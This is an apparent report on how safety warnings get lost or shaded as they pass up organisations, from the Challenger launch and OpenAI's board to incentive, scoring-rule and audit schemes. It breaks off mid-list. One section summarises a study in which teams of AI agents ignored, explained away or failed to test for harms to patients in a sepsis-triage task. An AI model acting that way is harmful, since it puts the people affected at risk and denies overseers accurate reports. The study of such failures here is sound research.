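*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* models a sender who must convince several intermediaries in turn before reaching the decision maker. It identifies two natural strategies, aiming the case at the next person up or at whoever is hardest to persuade, and both yield the same payoffs. An evaluator who needs three approvals might therefore present the evidence with the most resistant executive in mind.

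### The case for filtering

Layers also help by keeping false alarms away from the board. Whether a layer helps overall depends on how much more likely it is to pass on a real danger than a false alarm.

Suppose evaluators raise 100 warnings a year, of which 20 are real. Skilled reviewers pass 90% of the real ones and 40% of the false ones. Unskilled reviewers can't tell the difference and pass 80% of both.

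| Warnings | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by evaluators | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After one skilled layer | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| After three skilled layers | About 15 | About 5 | 74% |
| After three unskilled layers | About 10 | About 41 | 20% |

Three layers of skilled reviewers give the board a short list it can take seriously, but they filter out about five real dangers. That loss may be acceptable when the dangers are minor faults, but far too great when they are catastrophic. Three layers of unskilled reviewers filter out half the real dangers and leave the list no more trustworthy than before.

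Incentives can make a skilled reviewer filter reports almost as poorly as an unskilled one. A warning about a real danger delays a launch as much as a false alarm does, so a team lead who mainly wants to launch has the same reason to block either. The filtering argument also assumes that reviewers know something the evaluator doesn't, such as the results of other tests. A reviewer who has only the evaluator's summary can judge little beyond whether it is well written.

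### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the people who decided to launch did not know about the recent history of problems with the seals, and would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

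NASA certified each flight through four levels, with contractors at Level IV, project managers at Level III, program manager Arnold Aldrich at Level II and associate administrator Jesse Moore at Level I. In July 1985, after a backup O-ring eroded on a flight, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers, and the O-ring seals did not come up in the several inches of readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight.

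On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, objected to flying in the cold.

| Layer | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | Advised against launching with the seals below 53°F, when forecasters expected temperatures in the 20s |
| Thiokol's managers | Left the conference call for about half an hour, then called the data inconclusive and recommended launch |
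| Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz | Considered the matter settled and did not tell Aldrich |
| Aldrich | Spoke to Mulloy at about 11:30 p.m. about bad weather where ships were to recover the boosters, but heard nothing about the seals |
| Moore | Heard nothing about the objection |

Some of the information may have been lost through honest misunderstanding. After a first call that afternoon, Reinartz's deputy thought that Thiokol was asking for a delay and that Aldrich should know. Reinartz, on the same call, heard only questions that needed looking into. He later confirmed that he had made the decision not to take the matter to Level II.

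Mulloy defended his silence with the filtering argument. He testified that the seals were "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved", that no launch rule had been broken, and that managers at his level solved many problems without involving Aldrich or Moore. Filtering was a poor fit for this case, though it is sensible as a general policy, because the dispute was about a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and the people who knew the part best had opposed the launch.

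At NASA one loss led to the next, whereas the simple arithmetic assumes that each layer is a separate chance of loss. Once Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation, everyone above them could truthfully say that the contractor supported the launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had said during the call that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. At about 5 a.m. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that the issue had been resolved. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed, but he was outside the launch decision chain and said nothing to Aldrich or Moore.

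Backup routes for reporting problems also failed. A joint task force was studying the seals, but it did not report to Level II. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also reports that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call.

The commission's view that managers failed to pass on what they knew has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that engineers and managers had gradually come to regard damaged seals as normal, and were following NASA's rules rather than hiding a danger. The commission's own evidence partly supports her, since the commission found that neither Thiokol's management nor the Level III managers had believed the damage was critical. If Vaughan is right, much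 of the distortion was error rather than shading, and better incentives alone would not have removed it.

### What OpenAI's board knew in 2023

At OpenAI, the dispute is about the last layer of reporting, from the chief executive to the board. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

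Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports her most relevant claim, that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which left directors basically unable to tell how well those processes worked. If that is true, it hardly matters how candid the layers below were, because the fractions that each layer passes on multiply, and one layer that passes nothing reduces the total to zero.

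Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after Altman's return, responded for the company, saying he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues. In a statement that PYMNTS also reported, he said an independent review had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. Taylor and fellow director Larry Summers made a similar point in a published rebuttal citing the law firm WilmerHale's review, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* noted. These replies address why the board dismissed Altman but do not settle whether directors had accurate information about safety processes. A board can lose confidence in a chief executive's candour without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

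A 2026 New Yorker article, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, says Altman briefed the board for many hours at one meeting without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Director Tasha McCauley heard about it only because an employee took her aside as she was leaving.

In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had not told her the truth when he said the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Toner also testified about a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", though he had later backed Altman's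 return. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict does not settle who is right about the board.

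Some of the omissions may have innocent explanations. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT internally as a low-key research preview, and developers had had access to the underlying model for months, so an executive might have thought the launch too minor to report to the board. Failing to report a skipped safety review is harder to explain that way, because overseeing safety was part of the board's job.

OpenAI's safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can now ask for a release to be delayed, and Altman left the committee in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter may also attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions. This makes the final reader more independent, but if the information has already passed through the executives, he receives any distortion they added.

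### Teams of AI agents

Warnings can get lost even when nobody benefits from it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. None of the agents had a salary, shares or a career to protect.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. For the two weakest models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. But stronger models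 did not always have bigger gaps. In a task to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

The researchers had another model read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to discover that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it after discovering the harm. Agents that noticed a problem outside their own assignment sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

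| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Safety gain over an ordinary team (percentage points) | Share of gain explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13, possibly due to chance | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, and it set out what a safe system had to do. The document hardly affected how often agents tested or found problems, and seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks, though with one model it closed only part of the gap in the news task.

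Reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Requiring coders to report every safety concern to the manager, who would then decide what to do, did not reliably help either. Of the remedies, that rule is the closest to an AI company's reporting line. Its weakness is that a coder who never tests the whole system has nothing to report.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks designed to force a choice between safety and business goals. The link between these behaviours and the safety gap was also much weaker in the news task. But in a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, a similar remedy worked with Claude Opus 4.1, the model that had shown a clear gap. An ethics lead with authority over the team, placed outside the normal chain of delegation, made the team's proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

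## Pay schemes meant to make an honest forecast pay best

In most of the experiments described so far, telling the truth cost people money. A *truth-inducing scheme* is a pay rule under which reporters earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe. A company with such a rule for safety findings could rely less on its evaluators' consciences. Economists have known how to write one for factory output since the 1970s, but writing one for the risk that a safeguard will fail is much harder.

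### The Soviet bonus scheme

Soviet factory managers had the usual reason to understate what they could produce, since a low target made the bonus easier to earn. In a reform that began in 1971, planners let each factory choose its own target and tied the bonus to that choice. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out how a manager should respond. Leaving aside a fixed sum that doesn't affect the choice, the bonus rises by β for every unit forecast. It rises by a smaller amount, α, for every unit produced above the forecast, and falls by a larger amount, γ, for every unit of shortfall:

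bonus = β × forecast + α × surplus − γ × shortfall, with γ > β > α > 0

Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 3, and the manager knows that the factory will produce 80 units.

| Forecast | Bonus for the forecast | Surplus or shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | +20 | 140 |
| 80 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| 100 | 200 | −60 | 140 |

The manager earns 2 for each unit promised and delivered, but only 1 for each unit delivered without a promise. The manager loses 1 for each unit promised but not delivered, because the penalty of 3 exceeds the 2 paid for the promise.

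The same rule could apply to the product team that expects its safeguard to stop 97% of attacks but commits to 90%. At rates of $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 per percentage point, the team would earn $187,000 if it committed to 90% and achieved 97%, but $194,000 if it committed to 97% and achieved it. Committing to less than it expects would therefore cost the team $7,000.

Managers rarely know their output in advance. A manager who raises the forecast by one unit gains β − α if output turns out to be higher than the forecast, and loses γ − β if it turns out to be lower. Raising the forecast is worthwhile until the two balance, which happens when the chance of falling short is

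(β − α) ÷ (γ − α)

With rates of 1, 2 and 3, that chance is one-half, so the manager forecasts the median. If output is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, the best forecast is 80. If the planners raise γ to 5, the chance falls to one-quarter and the best forecast falls to 70. Whoever sets the rates therefore chooses which quantile the manager reports, and so how cautious the forecast is. The Soviet rules required γ to be at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it. At those limits, managers would forecast the median.

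A board that wants teams to keep their promises about safeguards 95% of the time could set the rates at 1, 2 and 21 without knowing what any team can achieve. Weitzman recommended setting the rates in proportion to the value of an unexpected extra unit, the value of a promised one and the loss from an unexpected shortfall. The shortfall rate, γ, should be large because stopping fewer attacks than planned may do great damage, while stopping more brings a modest benefit.

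The scheme works less well on managers who dislike risk. Suppose output will be either 60 or 100, with equal chances. At rates of 1, 2 and 3, a forecast of 60 pays either 120 or 160, and a forecast of 100 pays either 80 or 200. Both average 140, but a cautious manager will forecast 60. Weitzman expected this, and noted that planners who don't know how much a manager dislikes risk can no longer tell which quantile the forecast represents.

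### Truth-inducing pay in the laboratory

*Slack in participative budgeting* (Waller, 1988) describes an experiment that switched participants from pay that rewarded slack to a truth-inducing scheme. According to Stevens, the switch significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral participants.

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) had participants do a production task under either a truth-inducing or a slack-inducing pay scheme, and varied whether the superior knew how much they could produce. Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing scheme when the superior did not know, but about the same under both schemes when the superior did. A company would therefore gain most from truth-inducing pay where evaluators know things that executives can't check, which is also where it has the most trouble confirming that the scheme works.

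A simpler rule may work as well. Stevens reports that in a 1991 experiment by Chow and others, a minimum budget based on past performance reduced slack as effectively as a truth-inducing scheme. But this minimum requires a history of similar work and gives people a reason not to do too well this year.

The clearest numbers come from Hobson and colleagues, who compared the students in Stevens's experiment with 52 others. The second group earned 10 cents for each unit in the budget and 5 cents for each unit above it, and lost 15 cents for each unit of shortfall. These rates follow Weitzman's scheme, in the ratio used above. A student who made 15 units earned $1.50 with a budget of 15 and 75 cents with a budget of zero. In the first group, a student could gain the same 75 cents by padding the budget. Paying that amount for an honest budget instead cut slack from about 41% to 4%.

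The pay scheme also affected what students thought of slack. On Stevens's seven-point question about whether heavy slack was unethical, students whose pay rewarded slack averaged 4.81, and 65% agreed that it was. Those whose pay rewarded accuracy averaged 3.83, and 35% agreed. Both groups understood that the company wanted accurate budgets. Hobson and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to see a moral question when honesty conflicts with their own interest.

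A simpler explanation is that a low budget under accurate-budget pay mostly hurts the person who sets it, so there is less to condemn. But if the researchers are right, a company that pays for honesty may weaken the sense that padding is wrong, which would be a problem if it later dropped the scheme or left some reports outside it. Each student worked under only one scheme, so the experiment can't show whether the change in attitude lasts.

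### Divisions that compete for the same resources

Weitzman's scheme assumes that a forecast affects only the bonus. At an AI company, teams compete for computing power, and a team that forecasts impressive results may get more of it. A manager could then forecast too high, accepting a smaller bonus in return for more computing power.

Groves's *Incentives in Teams* (1973) gives a pay rule for this case. Each manager's pay depends on their own division's actual profit plus the *reported* profit of the others. Headquarters divides the resources to maximise total reported profit. When a manager reports honestly, headquarters is maximising the same sum that determines that manager's pay, so lying can never raise it. This holds whatever the other managers report, and headquarters needs no information beyond the reports and the results.

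The weakness of the Groves mechanism is that managers all gain if they all exaggerate. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, tested this with 198 students and employees of a German university, who played division managers in pairs for ten rounds. Each reported a productivity figure from 1.4 to 2.1. When both true figures were 1.8, each manager earned 8.4 points if both told the truth and 10.2 if both reported 2.1. But a manager who expected the other to report 2.1 could earn 10.8 by telling the truth, so agreements to exaggerate should not have lasted.

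When pairs of participants could not communicate, 44% of reports under the Groves scheme were truthful, and most of the untruthful ones looked like confusion or generosity. When pairs could use an anonymous chat before reporting, 21.5% were truthful and the average exaggeration more than tripled. Participants kept over 95% of their agreements to misreport, even in the last rounds, when a partner had little chance to retaliate. A 10% chance of a random audit each round reduced the exaggeration but did not end the collusion.

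In Groves's model, managers communicate only with the head of the organisation. Team leads at an AI company talk to each other every day, so the version of the experiment with the chat is the better guide to their behaviour. Many participants also failed to see that honesty paid best. Only 63% of those without the chat and 50% of those with it answered correctly when asked afterwards for the best response to a partner's report.

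Headquarters did better by giving each manager 10% of the firm's actual profit, and even better when the managers could chat, because talking helped them coordinate. But profit sharing works when a bad report hurts the owner. At an AI company, profit sharing would mean shares or a launch bonus, which give an evaluator a reason to understate a risk that falls mostly on outsiders.

### Scoring a risk estimate

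Neither scheme directly fits an evaluator who reports a 30% risk, because the event being forecast either happens or doesn't. Statisticians use scoring rules for such forecasts instead. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines a rule as strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

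The *Brier score* is the best-known example. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the safeguard breaks and 0.09 if it holds. For an evaluator who believes the probability is x and reports r, the expected score is

x(1 − x) + (r − x)²

The first part doesn't depend on the report, so the second part is the full cost of lying. It is zero only when r equals x.

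In the invented example, an evaluator whose true estimate is 30% can report just under 20%, the release threshold, and gain a launch worth $10,000 to them. We assume for now that outside testers attack the safeguard whether or not the board releases the model, so there is always a result to score. The lower forecast worsens the expected score by (0.10)², or 0.01, so the launch outweighs the loss under any scheme that pays less than $1,000,000 per unit of score.

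Such a scheme would be hard to use in practice. Suppose the company paid $1,000,000 × (1 − Brier score), and an honest evaluator put the chance that the safeguard would break at 30%. The evaluator would receive $910,000 if it held and $510,000 if it broke. The company could deduct a flat $790,000 to bring the evaluator's expected pay down to zero, but the evaluator would then receive $120,000 if the safeguard held and owe the company $280,000 if it broke.

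A scheme that a company could afford would reduce shading very little. In the earlier model of shading, the evaluator's guilt, effort and fear of discovery amount to a penalty of $50 per squared percentage point, or $500,000 per unit of Brier score. A bonus of $50,000 per unit would raise that penalty by a tenth, and the evaluator would shade beliefs up to 13.5 percentage points above the threshold instead of 14.1.

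A Brier score squares the forecast error, so a small lie barely worsens the expected score. Shading a 22% belief to just under 20% worsens it by 0.0004, so the scheme would have to pay $25 million per unit of score to offset a launch worth $10,000 to the reviewer. The score therefore deters shading least for findings closest to the threshold, where a small shift changes the decision.

People also respond badly to such weak incentives when they have no stake in a launch. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the exact probability that a computer had picked a red urn and asked them to report it. A version of the Brier score determined their chance of winning $8, which should make honesty best even for people who dislike risk. Misreporting by 10 percentage points lowered the overall chance of winning by 1 percentage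 point, worth about 8 cents.

All the students read that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. Among those who also saw how each report affected their chances, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% among those who did not see these numbers. The false reports tended toward 50%, apparently because some students wanted a better chance of winning if the less likely urn came up. An evaluator who did the same could estimate 17% but report 22%, and so delay a model that the board would otherwise have released.

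A company that tells evaluators only that honesty pays best, and offers the details on request, may not get the results Danz and colleagues did. In the experiment, only one of the 60 students who did not see the numbers asked for them, but evaluators with $10,000 at stake would be more likely to ask.

### Offsetting the gain from a launch

Removing the evaluator's stake in the decision is cheaper than paying enough to outweigh it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who care what the decision maker does. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park, but the forecaster has ties to the owner of an indoor banquet hall. Boutilier shows that the forecaster will be honest if the payment for the forecast and the forecaster's gain from the decision add up to a proper scoring rule.

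The evaluator could be paid $10,000 whenever the board holds a model back, to match the launch bonus. The evaluator would then earn the same from a launch or a delay, so even a small payment for accuracy would make honesty the best choice. Removing the launch bonus would have the same effect and save the money.

To set the offset correctly, the company has to know the evaluator's stake in the launch. Suppose the launch is worth $10,500 to the evaluator, which leaves $500 after the offset, and the scheme pays $50,000 per unit of score. An evaluator with no dislike of lying can still gain by understating a belief that is up to 10 percentage points above the threshold. An offset of $12,000 would be too large and would reward false alarms. A promotion or a product team's goodwill is also harder to value than a bonus.

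Boutilier derives limits on how far an expert will misreport when the decision maker knows only roughly what stake the expert has in the decision. The limits are tighter if the payment rule penalizes errors more sharply near the probabilities at which the decision changes. A company whose decision changes at a 20% risk could therefore spend most of what it pays for forecasts on accuracy around 20%, and worry less about whether a risk reported as 60% is really 70%.

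None of these schemes is practical for top executives. A large launch can be worth millions of dollars to a co-founder, and few boards would pay an executive that much for agreeing to a delay.

### When the board holds the model

The discussion so far has assumed that the safeguard is always tested, but it may never be if the board holds the model back. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that an ordinary proper scoring rule then fails to produce honest reports, because the forecast affects whether there will be an outcome to score.

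An evaluator with no stake in the launch might earn $10,000 × (1 − Brier score) after a release. If they earn nothing when the model is held back, the scheme itself gives them a reason to want a launch. The last column adds a fixed payment for models that are held back.

| Belief | Report | Board's decision | Average pay if a held model pays nothing | Average pay if a held model pays $8,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
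| 15% | 15% | Release | $8,725 | $8,725 |
| 15% | 20% | Hold | $0 | $8,400 |
| 30% | Just under 20% | Release | About $7,800 | About $7,800 |
| 30% | 30% | Hold | $0 | $8,400 |

Without the fixed payment, an evaluator who believes the risk is 30% can expect to gain about $7,800 by reporting a lower risk. The fixed payment is $8,400, which is what an evaluator who believes the risk is exactly 20% would expect to earn from a release. With this payment, evaluators do best by reporting honestly whether they believe the risk is above or below the 20% threshold.

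The fixed payment also makes shading more expensive. An evaluator with a 30% belief now gives up $600 by reporting just under 20%, compared with $100 if every model were scored in the ordinary way. The company could therefore offset a launch worth $10,000 to the evaluator by paying about $167,000 per unit of score instead of $1,000,000, which is still a lot of money. The fixed payment also gives every report of 20% or more the same $8,400, so the board can't rely on the difference between 25% and 75%, and an evaluator who ran no tests at all could report a high risk and still be paid.

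Another approach is to make some decisions at random. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes scoring rules that divide the score by the probability of the action taken. If the board released at random one in 20 of the models it would otherwise hold, and multiplied the evaluator's score by 20 in those cases, the expected score would no longer depend on the decision. No responsible board would release a model that might help with biological weapons to score a forecast, but it could pick held models at random and pay outsiders to attack them in a closed setting.

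*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes a scheme in which the decision maker doesn't have to choose at random. The decision maker has a separate source of information about one of the options and pays forecasters for predicting what it will show. For example, an evaluator could forecast the result of a second team's test, which the company would run whether or not it released the model. The choice of source matters a great deal, because evaluators who are paid for predicting an executive's later opinion will learn to predict the executive rather than assess the model.

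A company could also make two evaluators compete. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), each forecaster earns their own score minus the other's. One gains exactly what the other loses, so they can't both profit by steering the decision toward an option that is easy to predict. But competition doesn't remove a stake they share. If each gains $10,000 from a launch, both can report 19%, tie, and collect the money.

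### Rare disasters

Scoring forecasts works only over many outcomes, and the most important risks occur too rarely to provide them. If a company released 100 models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 37% chance that none of them did. In that case, an evaluator who had reported 0.1% every time would score slightly better than one who had honestly reported 1%.

The Brier score gives an especially weak incentive to report small risks honestly. An evaluator who believes the risk is 1% and reports 0.1% worsens the expected score by only 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the penalty for reporting a 30% risk as 20%. The logarithmic score, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is much more sensitive. Its expected penalty for reporting 1% as 0.1% is half that for reporting 30% as 20%. But nearly all of the penalty comes in the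 one case in a hundred when the disaster happens. By then the evaluator may have left, the company may be in court, and the lost bonus will matter little.

### The ratchet, and forecasters who can change the result

Ratcheting, or setting a harder target after a good result, was also a problem in Soviet planning. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues describe the conventional view that managers respond by producing less than they could.

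Truth-inducing pay can still give managers a reason to forecast low if planners use the forecasts to set later targets. In the Soviet scheme, planners first proposed a tentative target, and the bonus depended on how far the manager's own forecast exceeded it. Suppose the bonus rate is 2 per unit. A manager who promises and delivers an extra unit earns 2 more this year. If planners respond by raising the tentative target by half a unit, the manager loses 1 in every later year that the higher target stays in place, which cancels the gain after two years.

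Soviet planners responded to the ratchet by fixing the tentative targets and rates for five years. Weitzman thought this made the problem much less acute, though the rules vaguely allowed targets to change in extraordinary situations. Snowberger (1977), in a comment also titled *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extended the analysis to two periods, in which planners adjust targets after seeing the first result. An AI company couldn't fix targets for five years, since the model under test may be obsolete in one, but it could promise that a team's good result won't raise that team's commitment for, say, the next two models. The company would give up some pressure to improve, and it would have to resist breaking the promise when a rival announced a better safeguard.

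Forecasters may also be able to influence the outcome, which is often useful in a factory. Weitzman showed that a manager who can avoid a shortfall by working harder will do so if they would rather do that than take the penalty, so output ends up closer to the forecast. Similarly, a product team that promises a 97% success rate and then works nights to reach it has done what the company wanted.

An evaluator can influence the outcome they forecast. Someone who predicts that outside testers won't break a safeguard can give them poor documentation or too little time, while someone who predicts a break can mention where to look. Boutilier cites work by Shi and others on experts who can change the probabilities after making a forecast. One precaution is to keep the forecaster away from the test that settles the forecast, but in a small team the person who knows enough to make a good forecast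 may also be the only one who can explain the system to outsiders.

### Forecasts that a company could score within months

Some claims in a safety case will never have a clear outcome. Nobody can score "severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely" unless the misalignment exists and someone notices it. But many of the smaller judgements that support such a claim are about the results of tests the company could run soon, such as outside red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and bug bounties, which pay members of the public to report flaws.

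| Forecast | What settles it | Possible when the board holds the model? | How someone could distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red-teamers will break this safeguard within 90 days | Their report | Yes, if they have access to the unreleased model | Limit their time, access or information |
| The bug bounty will pay for at least one serious flaw by March | Payment records | Seldom, unless the company invites people privately | Offer small rewards or define "serious" narrowly |
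| A second team will get a score above the danger threshold | A repeat evaluation | Yes | Share the first team's methods and blind spots |
| Better prompting and tools will raise the score by 10 points within six months | A repeat evaluation at a set date | Yes | Put little effort into the second attempt |

Repeat evaluations are probably the best place to start, since they don't require a release and the company controls their timing. They would also help reveal how hard the first team tried. An evaluator who knows the first test was half-hearted should expect a second team to do better, and would lose by forecasting otherwise.

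Anthropic could attach forecasts to one Risk Report and publish the results in the next. OpenAI could add a probability and a date to each condition that would invalidate its documented justification for accepting a risk.

Exposing shading takes a fair number of forecasts. Suppose an evaluator always believes the risk is 30% and always reports 19%. Over ten forecasts, the reported figure implies about two broken safeguards and the evaluator privately expects three, a gap that chance could easily produce. Over 50, the figures are 9.5 and 15, and the gap is about twice the variation that chance would normally produce. A large evaluation may contain dozens of such questions, but they are not independent. If 50 questions all concern the same safeguard, one attack could settle most of them at once, which would provide evidence closer to one result than to 50.

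Payments for these forecasts could be small if the company has already removed the launch bonus. A published record might matter more than the money, because concern for their reputations seemed to restrain the students in Stevens's experiment. A record kept over several years would also help people who raise an alarm, because one false alarm looks less damaging beside 40 forecasts that were about right.

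Evaluators who choose their own questions can protect their track records by forecasting near-certain outcomes. Someone who isn't being scored should therefore write the questions before testing begins, and include some that the evaluators would rather not answer.

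## Audits and outside reviewers, and who pays them

A scoring rule can't reward an accurate forecast until the outcome is known. An audit can come sooner, because it only requires a second person to judge whether the evidence behind a report supports its figure. But auditors also have careers, and often clients, to protect, so they may slant their own reports.

### How often to check, and how large a penalty

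A person who cares only about money stops misreporting when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting

In the invented example, a launch is worth $10,000 to the evaluator. If the company audits one report in twenty and an audit always exposes shading, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 to deter shading. If an audit exposes shading only half the time, it has to exceed $400,000. No company could collect that much from an employee, and the worst it can usually do is dismiss the person. If dismissal costs the evaluator $100,000, the chance of detection has to be above 10%.

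Evaluators with scruples can be deterred with a smaller penalty. In the earlier model of shading, reporting a 30% belief as just under 20% cost the evaluator $5,000. Suppose that guilt and effort make up all of that cost. The expected penalty then has to outweigh only the remaining $5,000 of the gain from shading, so at a 5% audit rate a penalty of just over $100,000 is enough. Scruples reduce the required penalty much less for small lies. Moving a 22% belief below the release threshold costs the same evaluator only $200, so the penalty still has to exceed $196,000.

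A company can also make the same number of audits more effective by choosing which estimates to audit. Suppose it receives 40 risk estimates a year and can afford to audit two. If eight of the estimates fall between 15% and 20%, auditing two of those eight raises the audit rate for that group to 25%, and the necessary penalty falls to $40,000. An evaluator who believes the risk is 30% could avoid that higher audit rate by reporting less than 15%, but doing so would cost $11,250 in guilt and effort, which is more than the launch is worth. An evaluator who believes the risk is 22% could do the same for $2,450 and probably would. The company therefore also has to audit some lower estimates, chosen unpredictably.

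### Random audits in the laboratory

Accounting researchers have studied random audits since at least the 1990s. *The Effects of Pay Schemes and Probabilistic Management Audits on Subordinate Misrepresentation* (Chow, Hirst and Shields, 1995) reports an experiment on how random audits and pay schemes affect the way subordinates report private information when a company is allocating resources.

A later paper, *An Investigation of Monitoring Frequency and Slack Allowance on Reporting Honesty*, tests how people respond when audits become more or less frequent. Over 24 rounds, 123 students reported costs to an imaginary headquarters and kept any padding they added. For most of them, headquarters reviewed a quarter of the reports in one half of the experiment and three-quarters in the other. If a review found too much padding, the student lost all the padding from that round but paid no fine.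 The limit was either strict (25% of the maximum possible padding) or lenient (75%), but students knew only that headquarters would accept a "relatively low" or "relatively high" excess.

| Share of reports reviewed | Average slack, strict limit | Average slack, lenient limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, then 75% | 53% | 57% |
| 75%, then 25% | 44% | 64% |

The penalty was so mild that, while reviews were rare, a student who always took all the available slack would still have kept three-quarters of it on average. Most students took much less than the full amount, but so did the control group, which faced no reviews and took 62%. The students' own restraint therefore mattered more than the reviews, which lowered average slack by only about 7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

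Students who began with strict, frequent reviews took the least slack, and they did not take significantly more when the reviews became rarer. Under the lenient limit, students took more slack in the second half even when reviews became more frequent, apparently because they were learning how much they could get away with. On this evidence, a company that starts auditing safety reports would do better to begin with a strict year and relax later than to begin leniently.

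Audits can also weaken the honesty that keeps their cost down. The same paper describes a 2013 experiment by Margaret Christ, in which participants worked less hard when they took a formal control as a sign of distrust, but not when they were unsure why it was there. An audit will look like an accusation if it follows a quarrel between an evaluator and an executive, but probably not if it follows a lottery covering every team.

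Other experiments suggest that the audit rate is only part of what deters people. In *When the Boss is Far Away and There is Shared Pay*, participants thought an audit was more likely to catch them when the supervisor was closer, though the actual audit rate was the same. They also misreported less when the supervisor was closer, but the effect was weaker when their pay depended heavily on one another's. Kachelmeier and Shehata (1997) studied 240 people in groups of four and found that audits were less effective in Hong Kong and mainland China than in Canada, but only when reporters had little anonymity. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It*, the audit team's effectiveness did not significantly affect how truthfully people reported. People were less truthful when incentive pay was stronger and more truthful when their peers were honest.

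### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on outside auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water.

The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and to be recertified every two years. Auditors could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But the regulator considered the reports unreliable and hardly reviewed them. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although the measurements at a typical textile plant cost around $800. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

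Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
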